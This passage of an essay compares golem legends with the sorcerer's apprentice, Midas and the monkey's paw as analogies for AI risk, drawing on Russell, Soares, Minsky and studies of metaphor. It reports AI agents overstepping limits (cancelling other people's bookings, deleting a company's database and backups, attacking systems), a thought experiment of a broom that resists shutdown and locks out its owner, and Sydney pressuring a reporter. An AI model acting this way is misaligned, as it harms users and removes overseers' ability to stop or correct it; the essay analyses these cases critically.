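These systems fit neither kind of story, and the remedies those stories suggest would have done little in July. Better treatment would not have helped agents that weren't complaining, and a monitor that looked for hostility towards people would probably have found almost nothing. Shutting the agents down sooner, the equivalent of erasing the golem's letter, would have worked only if someone had known what they were doing. Tasks that could be done, an accepted way to report those that couldn't, and secure barriers between the agents might have prevented the attack.

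A bank whose managers set sales targets that the staff can't meet is a closer match than either story. The staff open accounts that customers never asked for, show each other how to do it, and know it breaks the rules, though most of them have no ill will toward the customers.

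## How does the golem compare with the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas?

The managers of that bank get exactly what they asked for. Writers on AI often sum up the tales of the sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas and the monkey's paw in almost the same words. That summary fits Midas well but hardly fits the apprentice, who asks for water, gets it, and can't make it stop.

### The three tales

The story of the sorcerer's apprentice goes back to Lucian's *Philopsuedes sive incredulus* ("The Lover of Lies"), a satire that Harland's *Egyptian wisdom* dates to about the 160s. In it, Eucrates describes his travels in Egypt with a magician, Pancrates. At each inn, Pancrates dressed a broom, a door bar or a pestle in clothes and spoke a spell, and it went off to fetch water and cook. Pancrates would not teach him the spell, so Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard its three syllables.

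The next day, while Pancrates was at the market, Eucrates sent the pestle for water, and it brought back a full pitcher. He told it to stop and become a pestle again, but it kept fetching water until the house was full. He cut it in two with an axe, and both halves began carrying water. Pancrates came back, turned both halves into wood and left him for good. Eucrates tells his listeners that he can still bring a pestle to life, but "that is only half the process", because he never learned how to turn it back.

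In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), the pupil has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He calls the broom spiteful and a "creature from hell", although it is only doing what he told it to. The old sorcerer comes home, sends both halves of the split broom into the corner and says that only their master can call them up as spirits. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and chops the broom into splinters, each of which becomes a new broom.

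In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Bacchus, the god of wine, owes King Midas a favour, and Midas asks that whatever he touches should turn to gold. He tries it on a twig, a stone and an apple and is delighted. But when he sits down to eat, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth, so he begs Bacchus to take the gift back. Bacchus sends him to wash at the source of a river, and the gold passes into the water.

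AI writers usually choose a grim ending for the Midas story. In the version that AI and Faith reports from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Midas turns his family to gold and dies of hunger. In Ovid's version, Midas has no daughter and does not starve to death. The daughter became famous through Nathaniel Hawthorne's children's version in the 1850s, and the starvation is at least as old as Aristotle, who mentions it in the *Politics*.

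The best-known wishing story in English is Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902). A soldier gives the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the father asks for £200 to pay off the house. The next day, a man from the factory reports that machinery has killed their son Herbert and offers £200 in compensation. About a week after the funeral, the mother makes her husband wish Herbert alive again. When something knocks at the door, the father, who has seen the body, uses the last wish, and his wife opens the door to an empty road.

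The table sets these tales beside three golem stories.

| Tale | Who gives the order | What is wrong with the order | Does the power grow? | Can anyone stop or undo it? | Who rescues whom | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice (Goethe, 1797) | A pupil, behind his master's back | Nothing, but he forgets the stopping word | Yes, the axe makes two brooms | Yes, with the word | The master rescues the pupil | Leave spirits to the master |
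| Midas (Ovid) | A king | It covers his food and drink | No | Yes, by washing in a river | The god rescues the king | Gold can't feed you |
| Monkey's paw (Jacobs, 1902) | A father | It names a sum but not a source | No, there are only three wishes | In part; the son stays dead | Nobody | Don't interfere with fate |
| Chelm golem (Arnold, 1674) | A rabbi | Nothing | Yes, every day | Yes, but it kills him | Nobody | Erase the letter in time |
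| Prague golem (Weisel, 1847) | A rabbi | Nothing, but he forgets the slip | No | Yes, by removing the slip | The rabbi rescues the city | Do without such a servant |
| Water errand (Rosenberg, 1909) | The rabbi's wife | It has no stopping point | No | Yes, the rabbi calls a halt | The rabbi rescues his wife | Choose your words carefully |

Like the golem, the apprentice has changed in the retelling. Goethe's broom fetches bathwater, and the apprentice tells it clearly that he has had enough but cannot make it stop. Two retellings place the fault in the wording of his order instead. Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021) describes a BBC lecture in which Russell used both Midas and the apprentice, and says that the apprentice "didn't specify any limits". An excerpt published by Urbanomic turns the broom into a cleaner for whom no room is ever clean enough.

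### Midas and the incomplete objective

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made Midas the standard example of a badly chosen objective. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

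Suppose a palace holds 90 ornaments and 10 meals, and a machine scores a point for each object it turns to gold. The king cares about both gold and food, but the objective includes only gold. The machine scores 90 if it stops after the ornaments and 100 if it also turns the meals to gold, so the number of meals goes to its extreme value, zero. The meals would survive if the machine got no points for them, which is why Russell wrote "often".

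The golden touch is cruder than a machine that scores points for gold, because it doesn't optimise anything. It changes only what Midas touches, whereas the machine would search for more things to touch.

Russell proposes a machine that, like the robot in the off-switch game, is uncertain about what people want. The Future of Life Institute quotes him saying that Midas would want his robot to reply, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" The Institute also describes the formal version, in which the robot learns what a person wants by watching her, for instance that coffee matters to her in the morning. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty about the objective is crucial to machines that are provably beneficial to people.

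Ovid's text raises difficulties for the remedy. Bacchus already knows that the wish will hurt Midas, and grants it "with grief". He needs to object, rather than learn more about what Midas wants. A machine could know as much as Bacchus did and still grant the wish.

The other difficulty is that Midas enjoys his gift until he tries to eat. A robot that learned what he wanted by watching him that morning would conclude that he was happy with it. To do better, it would have to give more weight to older evidence, such as the ten days and nights he had just spent feasting with a friend. Because a person's actions can conflict, as Midas's do, designers have to decide which ones show what he really wants.

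### Soares's broom

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined in a talk at Google that Mickey had written a program for his broom (*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, 2017). The program gives a score to a full cauldron, estimates the score each possible action would lead to, and picks an action with a high estimate. Soares offered this as a better picture of AI risk than the Terminator, since the broom never rebels and only pursues its objective too effectively.

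The water-carrier in the earlier barrel example flooded the kitchen because it scored a point for every litre. Soares's broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so it gains no points for extra water. It still floods the room because it can't be certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Suppose that stopping now gives a 0.990 chance that the cauldron is full, and that continuing to pour gives 0.999. The gain is only 0.009, but the score has no penalty for continuing, so the broom keeps pouring.

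Suppose Mickey adds a penalty of 0.02 for flooding. If a flood is certain, continuing to pour is worth 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979, which is less than the 0.990 for stopping, so the broom stops. Any penalty above 0.009 would be enough in that case. But if the broom puts the chance of a flood at only 40 percent, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Continuing to pour is then worth 0.991, so the broom keeps pouring.

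The broom could also stop pouring and bar the door so that nobody can empty the cauldron, which would raise the chance of success to 0.998.

| What the broom does | Chance of a full cauldron | Value with no cost for floods | Value if a certain flood costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Pours on | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| Stops and bars the door | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

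With the new penalty, the broom keeps the floor dry but locks Mickey out of the room. He could add a penalty for barring doors too, but he would have to anticipate every such action.

He could also tell the broom that a 0.95 chance is good enough. The broom would then have no reason to keep pouring, but flooding the room gives a 0.999 chance, which is also good enough, so it would have no reason to prefer stopping. Soares wanted a system that would "not try too hard", and he said researchers did not yet know how to specify one.

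His broom also has a reason to resist the axe, just as the barrel-filling machine had a reason to disable its stop button. Lucian's and Goethe's have no such reason, and their halves get up and carry on because the spell still works on them.

Like the stop button argument, the calculation applies to programs that search for the highest expected score, which language models don't necessarily do.

### Minsky and the choice of means

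Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the apprentice and the monkey's paw to make a different point. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), he predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Coding agents now do much of this.

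He warned that people who let a servant choose how to reach their goals expose themselves to accidents, and that the risk grows with the number of methods the servant can choose from. They may not find out that it has misinterpreted their goals until it is too late to turn back.

The monkey's paw illustrates this better than Midas does. There is nothing wrong with wanting £200, and most ways of getting it would have pleased the Whites, whereas Midas's wish would have starved him however Bacchus granted it.

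AI agents now make mistakes of the first kind. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026), Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent asked to book a place in a full gym class, which got one by finding out how to cancel other people's reservations. Another agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and its backups. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

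That is useful to measure, but their explanation of the drift is less convincing. They write that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible, which doesn't fit OpenAI's o3 or the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The monkey's paw is an unfair example in one respect, because it works against Mr White. A holy man put the spell on it to show that people who interfere with fate do so "to their sorrow". A servant who merely took the wish for money literally would have had no reason to provide it through Herbert's death rather than, say, a forgotten bank account. If White had added "without hurting anyone", the paw would presumably have brought him some other sorrow. An AI agent picks a harmful method because it is quick or likely to succeed, so a rule against that method can help.

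Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes to misinterpret. He thought a sensible first wish would be to ask the genie what one wanted most, and in a later revision of the essay he added, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." This is a problem for Russell's robot. If Midas wants both limitless gold and an ordinary dinner, and has never noticed that they conflict, the robot can't find out which he prefers by watching him. It has to make him think about the conflict, which is a reason to have it ask questions.

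### Who uses the golem?

The most widely heard use of the golem's name in recent years came from *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk on 9 March 2023 in which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, warned about how fast companies were releasing AI. They spoke of "Gollem-class" AIs, a pun that the talk's chapter list spells out as GLLMM, for Generative Large Language Multi-Modal Model. They linked the name to clay that suddenly gains abilities its makers did not put there, but their use of it otherwise had almost nothing to do with the legend.

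None of the golems in the old tales does that, not even Elijah's, which only gets bigger. The blogger jd2504 also objects that the talk describes AI as having its own goal of increasing its capabilities and entangling itself with society.

Other writers have used the golem to argue for opposite policies. In a 2025 book excerpt in the Washington Examiner, the lawyer Michael Rosen takes it as a reason to welcome AI. He wants companies to adopt voluntary guidelines, fears that many regulations would "unduly shackle the golem", and asks for a kill switch in case of calamity. In the Atlanta Jewish Times, Rabbi Baroff groups the golem with Goethe's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as a warning about power that easily goes wrong, and urges caution and humility. Neither policy follows from the story. It is about a rabbi who makes one servant for his own town, so it gives little evidence about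 whether companies will keep rules they have written for themselves.

Schneier and Raghavan treat the golem as one more genie, "a creature that grants a wish exactly as worded", and say that it protects its community so ceaselessly that somebody has to stop it. This golem is closest to the one in I. L. Peretz's 1893 satire. A reader who commented on their essay thought that AI was neither a working animal nor a person, and suggested the golem as a category for the law to consider. Azriel Rosenfeld's 1966 essay took the same approach.

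People who bring up the golem are therefore often asking whether its maker should have made it, what it is, and who is responsible for it, while those who bring up Midas are asking about an instruction.

### Why did engineers prefer the other tales?

Minsky, Russell and Soares don't explain their choice of stories. One likely reason is the example of Norbert Wiener, who used the jinni, the apprentice and the monkey's paw. Minsky, who also worked at MIT, used the last two, and Russell's 2014 list includes a genie and the apprentice. Midas is not one of Wiener's three tales, so Wiener's influence can't be the whole explanation.

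Midas and the apprentice are also easier to express mathematically. "Everything I touch" and "a full cauldron" are already objectives, and the reader can see at once what they leave out. The golem of Chelm, which does chores and grows taller, has no objective that anyone could write down. Rosenberg's water errand is the golem story with a comparable order, but few people outside Jewish studies know it.

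Soares's slides suggest another reason to prefer the apprentice to the golem. He showed stills of Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, which most of his audience would have recognised, and complained about news articles that illustrate AI risk with the Terminator. A golem is a large, strong, man-shaped servant, so a picture of one would have invited the misunderstanding he was trying to avoid, by making people wonder whether it resents its work in a way that a picture of a broom doesn't.

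### What does each tale explain best?

Midas best illustrates an objective that leaves something out, and the monkey's paw best illustrates a reasonable goal reached by a terrible method. Lucian's apprentice, Eucrates, best illustrates people who can start a process they can't reverse. He is more useful here than Goethe's apprentice, who forgot the stopping spell, because Eucrates never learned it.

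The golem is a better analogy than the other stories in one respect, because its maker is an expert. Goethe's flood ends when somebody more skilled comes home, and his moral is that beginners should leave magic to the master. Applied to AI, that would mean keeping powerful systems away from the public and trusting the laboratories with them. But Soares said in 2017 that researchers themselves had a "very weak grasp" of how to align a highly capable system with any goal. Elijah and Loew are the most learned men in their towns, with nobody more skilled to rescue them, and Elijah dies while Loew nearly loses the city.

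The golem also works well for a long time before it causes trouble. Midas regrets his wish at his next meal, and the broom floods the house within the hour, but Loew has a reliable servant until the Friday he forgets to deactivate it. People who run AI systems are more likely to be in Loew's position, because a system that failed on its first day would be rejected before it reached a hospital.

Competition plays little part in any of these stories, but Harris and Raskin's talk is mostly about it. *Uncovering a new class of responsibilities* (Rupert, 2023) lists the talk's three rules: a new technology brings new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. In the interview *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Harris said that companies can't deploy AI that quickly "and also get it right". Goethe's poem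 would include such a race if a second apprentice served the same customers, and whichever apprentice waited for the sorcerer lost their business. The closest parallel in golem lore is the parable in the Jeremiah legend about an architect whose pupils undercut his prices.

The tales also leave out a problem that matters more for current systems. Every servant in them gets its task in words. Developers give language models instructions too, but training by reward can leave a model with a goal they didn't intend. Soares gives the example of human evolution, in which natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes yet produced people who want love, justice and good food, and who use birth control.

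Suppose a sorcerer trains a broom by praising it whenever the cauldron is full, and for a thousand days the cauldron takes exactly ten pails. The broom may have learned to fill the cauldron, or it may have learned to carry ten pails. Both would have earned the same praise every day, so the sorcerer can't tell from the broom's record which it learned. If he then buys a cauldron that takes six pails, a broom that learned to carry ten will make it overflow.

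## Do golem stories clarify or mislead thinking about AI risk?

Writers have used the golem story to argue both for and against new technology, whereas the King Midas story is told only as a warning. AI commentators mostly tell the golem story as a warning too, but Rabbi Byron Sherwin used it to defend biotechnology in his book *Golems Among Us* (2004), and the bioethicist Paul Wolpe used it in much the same way before a US presidential commission in 2010.

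### The golem as an argument for biotechnology

Charles Rubin, a political scientist, set out Sherwin's argument in The New Atlantis in 2013. The argument begins with an odd phrase in Genesis 2:3, which Sherwin takes to mean that God left the world for people to finish. On this reading, a rabbi who makes a golem is doing what God wants, provided he remembers where his power comes from and doesn't think he can make something out of nothing. Sherwin concludes that scientists may alter genes if they do it safely and wisely. He also applies the golem to embryos, since the word "golem" in Psalm 139 can mean an embryo. Rabbis had ruled that a golem is not a legal person, so he argues that researchers may use spare embryos from fertility clinics to help people who are already alive.

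His approval has limits. He opposes merging people with machines, and he calls corporations golems because lawmakers create them with words and could unmake them the same way. He says wisdom includes knowing when to stop, which for him is when our creations threaten to destroy us or become our masters. Rubin would like wisdom to include stopping well before that point.

Wolpe's subject was synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. According to Redfield, Wolpe told the commission that Judah Loew brought his golem to life with three letters of a "religious genetic code" and could end it by removing the first letter. Wolpe said that only the most righteous could bring a golem to life this way. He compared the letter to a "safety valve" and praised biologists for building one into their products. Redfield replies that biologists had only proposed such devices, and that "kill switch" would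 be a better name because they kill the cell.

Wolpe gives the Prague golem the letter that is erased to unmake the Chelm golem, but leaves out the part where the rabbi can't reach it. Writers on AI usually keep that part. Depending on where the storyteller stops, the story can teach either that the golem can be shut down or that it may grow beyond its maker's control.

The story is therefore poor evidence for either lesson. People told golem stories long before anyone built a computer, and would have told them whether or not AI turned out to be controllable. Someone who thinks engineers have a 40 percent chance of keeping control of AI should still think 40 percent after hearing a golem story. The stories may have lasted because they match experience, as Loew's forgotten slip does for anyone who has left a door unlocked, but that is only evidence that people are forgetful, which we already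 know.

### Redfield's and Rubin's objections

Redfield thinks Wolpe treated a modern legend as ancient ethics. The real Loew disapproved of Jewish magic and never mentioned a golem, so the legend can't show what he thought about creating life. Redfield compares citing the legend as Jewish ethics to citing King Arthur as evidence about British government.

He also objects that bioethicists merge different versions of the golem story. Laurie Zoloth, another bioethicist, called the golem an "all-powerful humanoid creature" but cited a rabbinic text in which it can't speak.

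Redfield also objects that they strip out the setting. Wolpe took the rabbi's righteousness as a sign that Judaism trusts good people to create life, but the rabbi is righteous because the persecuted Jews who told the story identified with him. Redfield says that using the rabbi's righteousness to reassure the public is like excusing a scientist from ethical scrutiny because she sits on an ethics commission.

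A late, invented story can still make a good point, so its date alone doesn't refute an argument that uses it. The objection works against Wolpe because he was telling the commission what religious traditions think, and that makes it important which tradition a story comes from and when. Redfield makes a similar mistake himself when he says that Yudel Rosenberg's golem malfunctions and has to be scrapped. In Rosenberg's book, it never gets out of control.

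Rubin is gentler with Sherwin, who knew that he was mixing old and new sources. Rubin checks one of Sherwin's favourite proofs, the Talmud's remark that a person can become God's partner in creation. The remark is about a judge who gives a completely true verdict, not about making things, and it says only that scripture regards the judge "as if" he were a partner.

Rubin's main point is that in most sources before the 20th century, the golem has no practical use and poses no danger. Making one takes extreme piety and learning, and the result is still defective. He ends by calling the golem a reminder of the limits of human power, because even the best people can only make something that is "clay throughout". He also complains that people meet even the most modest limits on research with "dire warnings of competitive disadvantage", which AI companies were still giving in 2026.

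Rubin is selective too. He reports that accounts differ on what a golem can do and how to make one, but then draws one body of wisdom from "the traditional golem". His history is more useful than his moral. If the early golem was mostly useless and harmless, it supports neither Sherwin's approval nor a warning about AI.

### Do the same charges apply to AI writers?

*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) retells the story of the forgotten Sabbath and says that versions of the golem narrative go back to the Torah, although the Sabbath story first appeared in print in 1834. It attributes the golem's failure to a ban in most Christian religions on people being godlike, which is a strange explanation for a Jewish story. Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, finds that Jewish sources typically treat imitating God's creation as permitted, though some are uneasy about it.

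*n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) puts the golem beside Pygmalion among stories about the dangers of "constructing and enslaving automata". But nothing goes wrong in Ovid's version, where Pygmalion falls in love with a statue he has carved, Venus brings it to life, and the couple marry and have a child.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a debate, running from the golem of Prague to military robots, about how much independence such beings should have and how to stop them turning on us. But the rabbis who debated golems mostly asked how to make one, whether it could speak and whether it was a person.

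*The Golem Lives On* (Lüdicke, 2016), the introduction to a chapter of the Jewish Museum Berlin's exhibition catalogue, applies the golem metaphor to any phenomenon or invention that gets out of hand, including political movements.

These mistakes do less harm than Wolpe's did, because most of these writers mention the golem without basing their arguments on it. The 2016 paper's argument about AI failures would be the same without the golem. The criticisms matter more when part of an argument depends on the story.

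### Do the golem's features "directly correspond" to AI's?

Radanliev rests part of his argument on the golem in a 2026 paper hosted by the University of Oxford. He compares it with Talos, a bronze giant who guarded Crete in Greek myth, with Pygmalion's statue and with several early machines. He reports that artificial agents throughout history share four features: limited autonomy, delegated authority, explicit override mechanisms and dependence on human oversight. He writes that these features "directly correspond" to concerns about AI, including alignment failures, human control and the ability to interrupt a system.

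The table checks the four features against his three mythical cases and against Frankenstein's creature, which he left out.

| Feature | Talos | Prague golem | Pygmalion's statue | Frankenstein's creature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited autonomy | Yes, he only patrols and attacks | Yes | No, she becomes a woman | No |
| Authority delegated by its owner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An override for its owner | No, an enemy finds his weak point | Yes, the slip | No | No |
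| Dependence on human oversight | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the golem combines obedience, silence, growth and unmaking. Talos has a single vein that a bronze nail keeps closed, and the sorceress Medea kills him by getting the nail out. The nail is a security hole that his owner never uses to stop him. Radanliev says he picked each case because it isolates one feature, and he set aside *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* as products of modern anxiety about technology. Cases picked this way cannot show what artificial beings have in common.

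Even the golem is only weakly linked to alignment failure, because nothing in the story of the forgotten slip corresponds to a badly chosen objective.

Radanliev's conclusion that the ethical risk comes from people rather than machines depends little on the myths. He defines moral agency as requiring intention, an understanding of moral norms and accountability, and he holds that AI systems lack it. If a reader accepts this, the responsibility has to be human, with or without the myth of Talos. Deciding who is responsible also doesn't show what the dangers are. A father is responsible for what his toddler does with scissors, but he still needs to know how the toddler could get hurt or hurt someone else.

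He concedes that the legend simplifies by making Loew the only author, whereas engineers, executives, regulators and users all shape a real system. This is a large concession in a paper about responsibility, because the hard question is how to divide the blame among hundreds of people, and a story with one rabbi can't help with that.

### The golem and Facebook

Ambrus handles the sources much better. He keeps the early, Chelm and Prague versions apart and quotes Christoph Arnold's letter describing the growing golem. He prefers the golem to Frankenstein's creature as an image of Facebook because the creature has a mind of its own and rebels, while the golem serves its master and still escapes his control. Ambrus can therefore assume that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, means well, as Loew did, and ask why things go wrong anyway.

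He answers that control enlarges the thing it is supposed to control. Facebook's managers add code to keep the platform in order, for instance to stop fraud such as the Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Most of these additions also make the platform richer and more attractive, so the managers have more to control.

Ambrus's idea may be right, and someone could test it by checking whether the changes Facebook made against fraud also increased the time people spent there. Ambrus doesn't do this. The golem stories can't replace that test, because the idea is Ambrus's own and nothing like it happens in them. Elijah's golem grows whether or not he gives it orders, and Loew never adds anything to his.

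The golem is also a poor analogy for the scandal he starts with, in which a researcher passed data from 50 million Facebook profiles to Cambridge Analytica, a political marketing firm. In the older tales, nobody else uses the rabbi's golem for their own purposes.

### What a story can do

Even if a story proves nothing about AI, it can help people think of something they would otherwise miss. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten found this solution without help.

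Other people first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. About three in ten of them solved the puzzle, and roughly three quarters did so after a hint that the story might help. In a 1983 follow-up, people who had compared two such stories did better than people who had read only one.

Most of the readers had read a story containing the answer minutes earlier but didn't see the connection. So a writer who says that AI is like a golem probably helps very little unless they point out which part of the story matters. The follow-up also suggests telling the golem story together with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Because a golem and a broom look nothing alike, a reader who compares them is more likely to notice that both are servants that do harm without wishing to.

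Stories can also suggest tests, such as a shutdown test based on Elijah's trick with the shoes, or a test of what a system does when its operator forgets about it, based on Loew's forgotten slip. Researchers can run both on real machines, and the results, unlike the stories, will be evidence.

Golem stories can mislead readers who also carry over the parts that don't match AI. In the story, a single word stops the golem, so a reader may assume that somebody at an AI company knows a similarly simple way to stop an AI.

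### Do metaphors change what people think about AI?

Analogies have shaped serious decisions. According to an essay from the Rockefeller Foundation, Lyndon Johnson's officials argued over Vietnam in 1965 largely by comparing it with earlier conflicts. Those who wanted to send troops cited Korea, while George Ball, the main dissenter, cited France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu.

The golem is one of many analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 55 analogies into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). His examples include AI as a "critical strategic asset" and a "generally enabling technology", according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. He argues that no analogy is strictly right or wrong, but that the choice could determine what policy looks like. For example,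 governments guard strategic assets but spread enabling technologies.

Experiments on how much metaphors influence people have given mixed results. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people the same crime statistics for an invented city but described crime as either a beast or a virus. People who read that crime was a beast were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher enforcement. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with some changes and found no such effect. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 review found that metaphorical messages persuaded people slightly better than literal ones, with a correlation of about 0.09, which means the metaphor accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's responses.

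A few studies have looked at AI in particular. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an experiment in a nationally representative survey, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of a myth. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film robots made a difference only in combination with the text.

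In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people work with a chatbot that was really a person typing. They varied only the description, comparing the chatbot to a toddler or an experienced butler, for example. People rated it higher when the description suggested low competence, presumably because it then did better than they expected. But people were keener to try systems described as highly competent, so a company has a reason to choose the metaphor that will later disappoint its users.

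*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) asked a representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected over 12,000 answers in a year. The metaphors and the impressions behind them accounted for about 21 percent of the differences in trust and 18 percent of those in willingness to adopt AI. These figures are much larger than Van Stee's, but they don't show that metaphors change minds, because someone who already trusts AI will probably choose a friendlier metaphor.

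None of these studies used the golem. The experiments on AI also measured whether people liked, trusted or supported it, and someone can become more worried about AI without understanding it any better. A useful test would give three groups the same short explanation of why AI might resist being switched off. One group would get no story, one would get the Chelm golem and one would get a robot revolt. Participants would then say whether a machine has to hate people to resist being switched off. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans to test metaphors and other ways of explaining AI, so the methods already exist.

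### The dybbuk and the maggid

Michael Rosen, the lawyer who takes the golem as a reason to welcome AI, proposes adding other figures from Jewish folklore to the analogy. His *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* divides commentators into those who think AI is becoming independent of people and those who think it will always be their tool, with optimists and pessimists in each group. He thinks people should embrace AI and keep control of it, a view he admits is "not terribly controversial".

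He finds this view in the golem partly by reading modern ideas into old texts. He quotes medieval instructions for making a golem and comments that AI scientists would recognise the process as programming, but the resemblance comes from the translator, who chose the word "program" for what the maker does with the alphabets.

The dybbuk is a restless spirit, usually of a dead person, that enters a living person and speaks through them. Rosen uses it to illustrate the idea that AI reflects human impulses, including bad ones. He mentions Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that in 2023 tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife. In this respect the dybbuk suits language models better than the silent golem does, because the models speak in a voice learned from other people.

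The remedy in the dybbuk story is misleading, however. A rabbi drives the spirit out, and the possessed person is well again. A language model learned its skills and its bad habits from much of the same material, so there is no separate, healthy model to restore.

Rosen's book *Like Silicon from Clay* adds the maggid, a good spirit that brings a scholar teachings from heaven. The most famous one visited Joseph Karo, the 16th-century rabbi who wrote the standard code of Jewish law. It spoke through Karo's mouth, taught him and scolded him for eating too much. It also promised that he would die a martyr, but he died of natural causes in his eighties. The maggid was much like a chatbot, a fluent adviser that was often helpful and sometimes confidently wrong, although Rosen uses it to represent people's better impulses.

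The reviewer in Hudson Institute's *The Golem in the Machine* was "intrigued, but not convinced" by Rosen's book, and thought its conclusion no more insightful than what people say at most AI policy summits. He then proposed his own version, in which America's AI industry is the golem, China is the dybbuk and the Judeo-Christian ethos may be the maggid. His version fits the three figures about as well as Rosen's does but leads to a quite different policy. Adding more figures to the analogy gives writers more ways to express views they already hold.

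### A story about protection

Rosenberg published his golem book in Russian-ruled Poland in 1909. In 1903, a mob in Kishinev, elsewhere in the Russian Empire, had killed about 49 Jews after a local newspaper accused Jews of murdering a Christian boy. In 1911, the police in Kyiv arrested Mendel Beilis, a Jewish clerk, on the same kind of charge, and he spent two years in prison before a jury acquitted him. Rosenberg's readers understood why a rabbi might want a strong servant who could prove such charges false.

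Retellings about technology usually leave out the mob, and without that threat the rabbi looks reckless for making a golem. Rosenberg's Loew has to weigh the risk of making a golem against the risk of a massacre. People who want to build powerful AI also claim to be answering a threat, such as disease or a hostile country that might build it first. Critics can dispute how serious that threat is, but a warning that leaves it out doesn't answer the builders' argument.

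The change also puts the golem on the side of the powerful. Redfield observes that the legendary Loew used his golem to defend a minority against the majority, while Wolpe used it to approve what the majority was already doing. The head of an AI company who compares himself to Loew claims sympathy that is due to a threatened community. His company may be frightened of its competitors, but it does not face expulsion, as Loew's community did in the legend.

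Wolpe argued in his defence that he had to translate "parochial religious ideas" into principles that everyone could accept. Jewish writers have also made the golem into a story about machines, as Gershom Scholem did when he named a computer after it, so outsiders didn't simply impose the comparison. But I. L. Peretz's satire keeps the persecution in the story and still finds fault with the protector. His golem kills so many attackers that the Jews of Prague worry there will be no gentiles left to light their stoves on the Sabbath, and the rabbi puts it back to sleep. It still lies in the synagogue attic, and nobody remembers the name that would wake it if the Jews needed it again.
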